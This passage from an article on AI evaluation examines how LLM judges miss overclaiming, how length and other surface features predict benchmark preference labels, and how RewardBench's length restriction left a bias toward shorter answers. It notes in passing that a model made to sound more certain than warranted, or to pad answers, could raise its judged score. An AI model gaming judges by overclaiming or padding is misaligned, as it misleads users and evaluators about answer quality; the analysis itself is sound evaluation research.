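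The experiment covers one narrow skill, and most of the judges were small, cheap models. But these judges were meant to look for overclaiming and still missed about two thirds of it. A judge on AlpacaEval isn't given that specific task and is probably no more likely to catch it. An intervention that makes a model sound more certain than it should could therefore raise the model's score, or at least lower it very little.

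### Labels that surface features can predict

Chen and colleagues also tested the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on an answer's length, on counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, and on short strings of characters. The predictors then predicted which of two answers the label favored, a task on which random guessing is right 50% of the time.

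| Labels | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Human judges agreed with each other on 81% of MT-Bench votes when ties were excluded. A predictor that never checks whether an answer is right gets more than halfway from chance to that rate. RM-Bench separates content from style best because it presents every answer in three styles, so style doesn't reveal the label.

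The predictors do use some content, however, because strings of three to five characters include many whole words, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. MT-Bench also pairs strong models with very weak ones, so a predictor that learns to recognize a weak model's writing will often identify the losing answer, even though voters may have rejected that answer because it was wrong. The 67.4% is therefore an upper limit on how much of the vote these surface features explain, and length is only one of them.

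RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, shows how a correction for length can backfire. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers restricted the length of the preferred answers so that a model couldn't score well by choosing the longer one. In the released data, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model can now gain points by preferring brevity. The longer answer is correct in the other 40.3%, so the restriction can't have applied to every pair.

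### What the newer results imply for old gains

The audit finds almost no length bias, and the study of labels finds that surface features predict the votes. These findings are compatible because the first is about judges and the second is about the labels used to check them. Suppose the longer answer is labelled better in 67 of 100 pairs. A judge that only counts words will agree with 67 labels. A judge that ignores length may also agree with 67, though not the same ones. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether a judge is reading the answers or only counting words.

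This explanation only partly works on MT-Bench. If voters prefer longer answers, judges that match about 80% of the decided votes should share some of that preference, unless they favor shorter answers in many of the cases where they disagree with people. If the judges don't do this, either the predictors must rely mostly on features other than length, or the audit's correlations must be too low.

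If the audit is right, the old gains from length depended partly on the judge. GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 points on AlpacaEval when asked for more detail, with the same model as the judge. A judge that favors length less might give it a smaller gain. Some gain would probably remain, because people also chose GPT-4's detailed answers over its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time in Hu and colleagues' study. Rescoring the old answers with Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4, which treated padding very differently, would roughly show how much the gains depend on the judge.

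GPT-4's high agreement with MT-Bench voters was the original argument for letting it replace them. That agreement still strongly suggests that GPT-4 votes much as people do, but the study of labels implies that it was never good evidence that either rewarded substance. It therefore can't rule out that the old gains came from length.

Newer gains also need caution because RewardBench's length bias is reversed. Someone who picks a reward model for its RewardBench score and uses it for best-of-n sampling may be selecting shorter answers for no good reason. A gain could therefore come from length bias even when answers get shorter, which wouldn't raise the usual suspicion about length.
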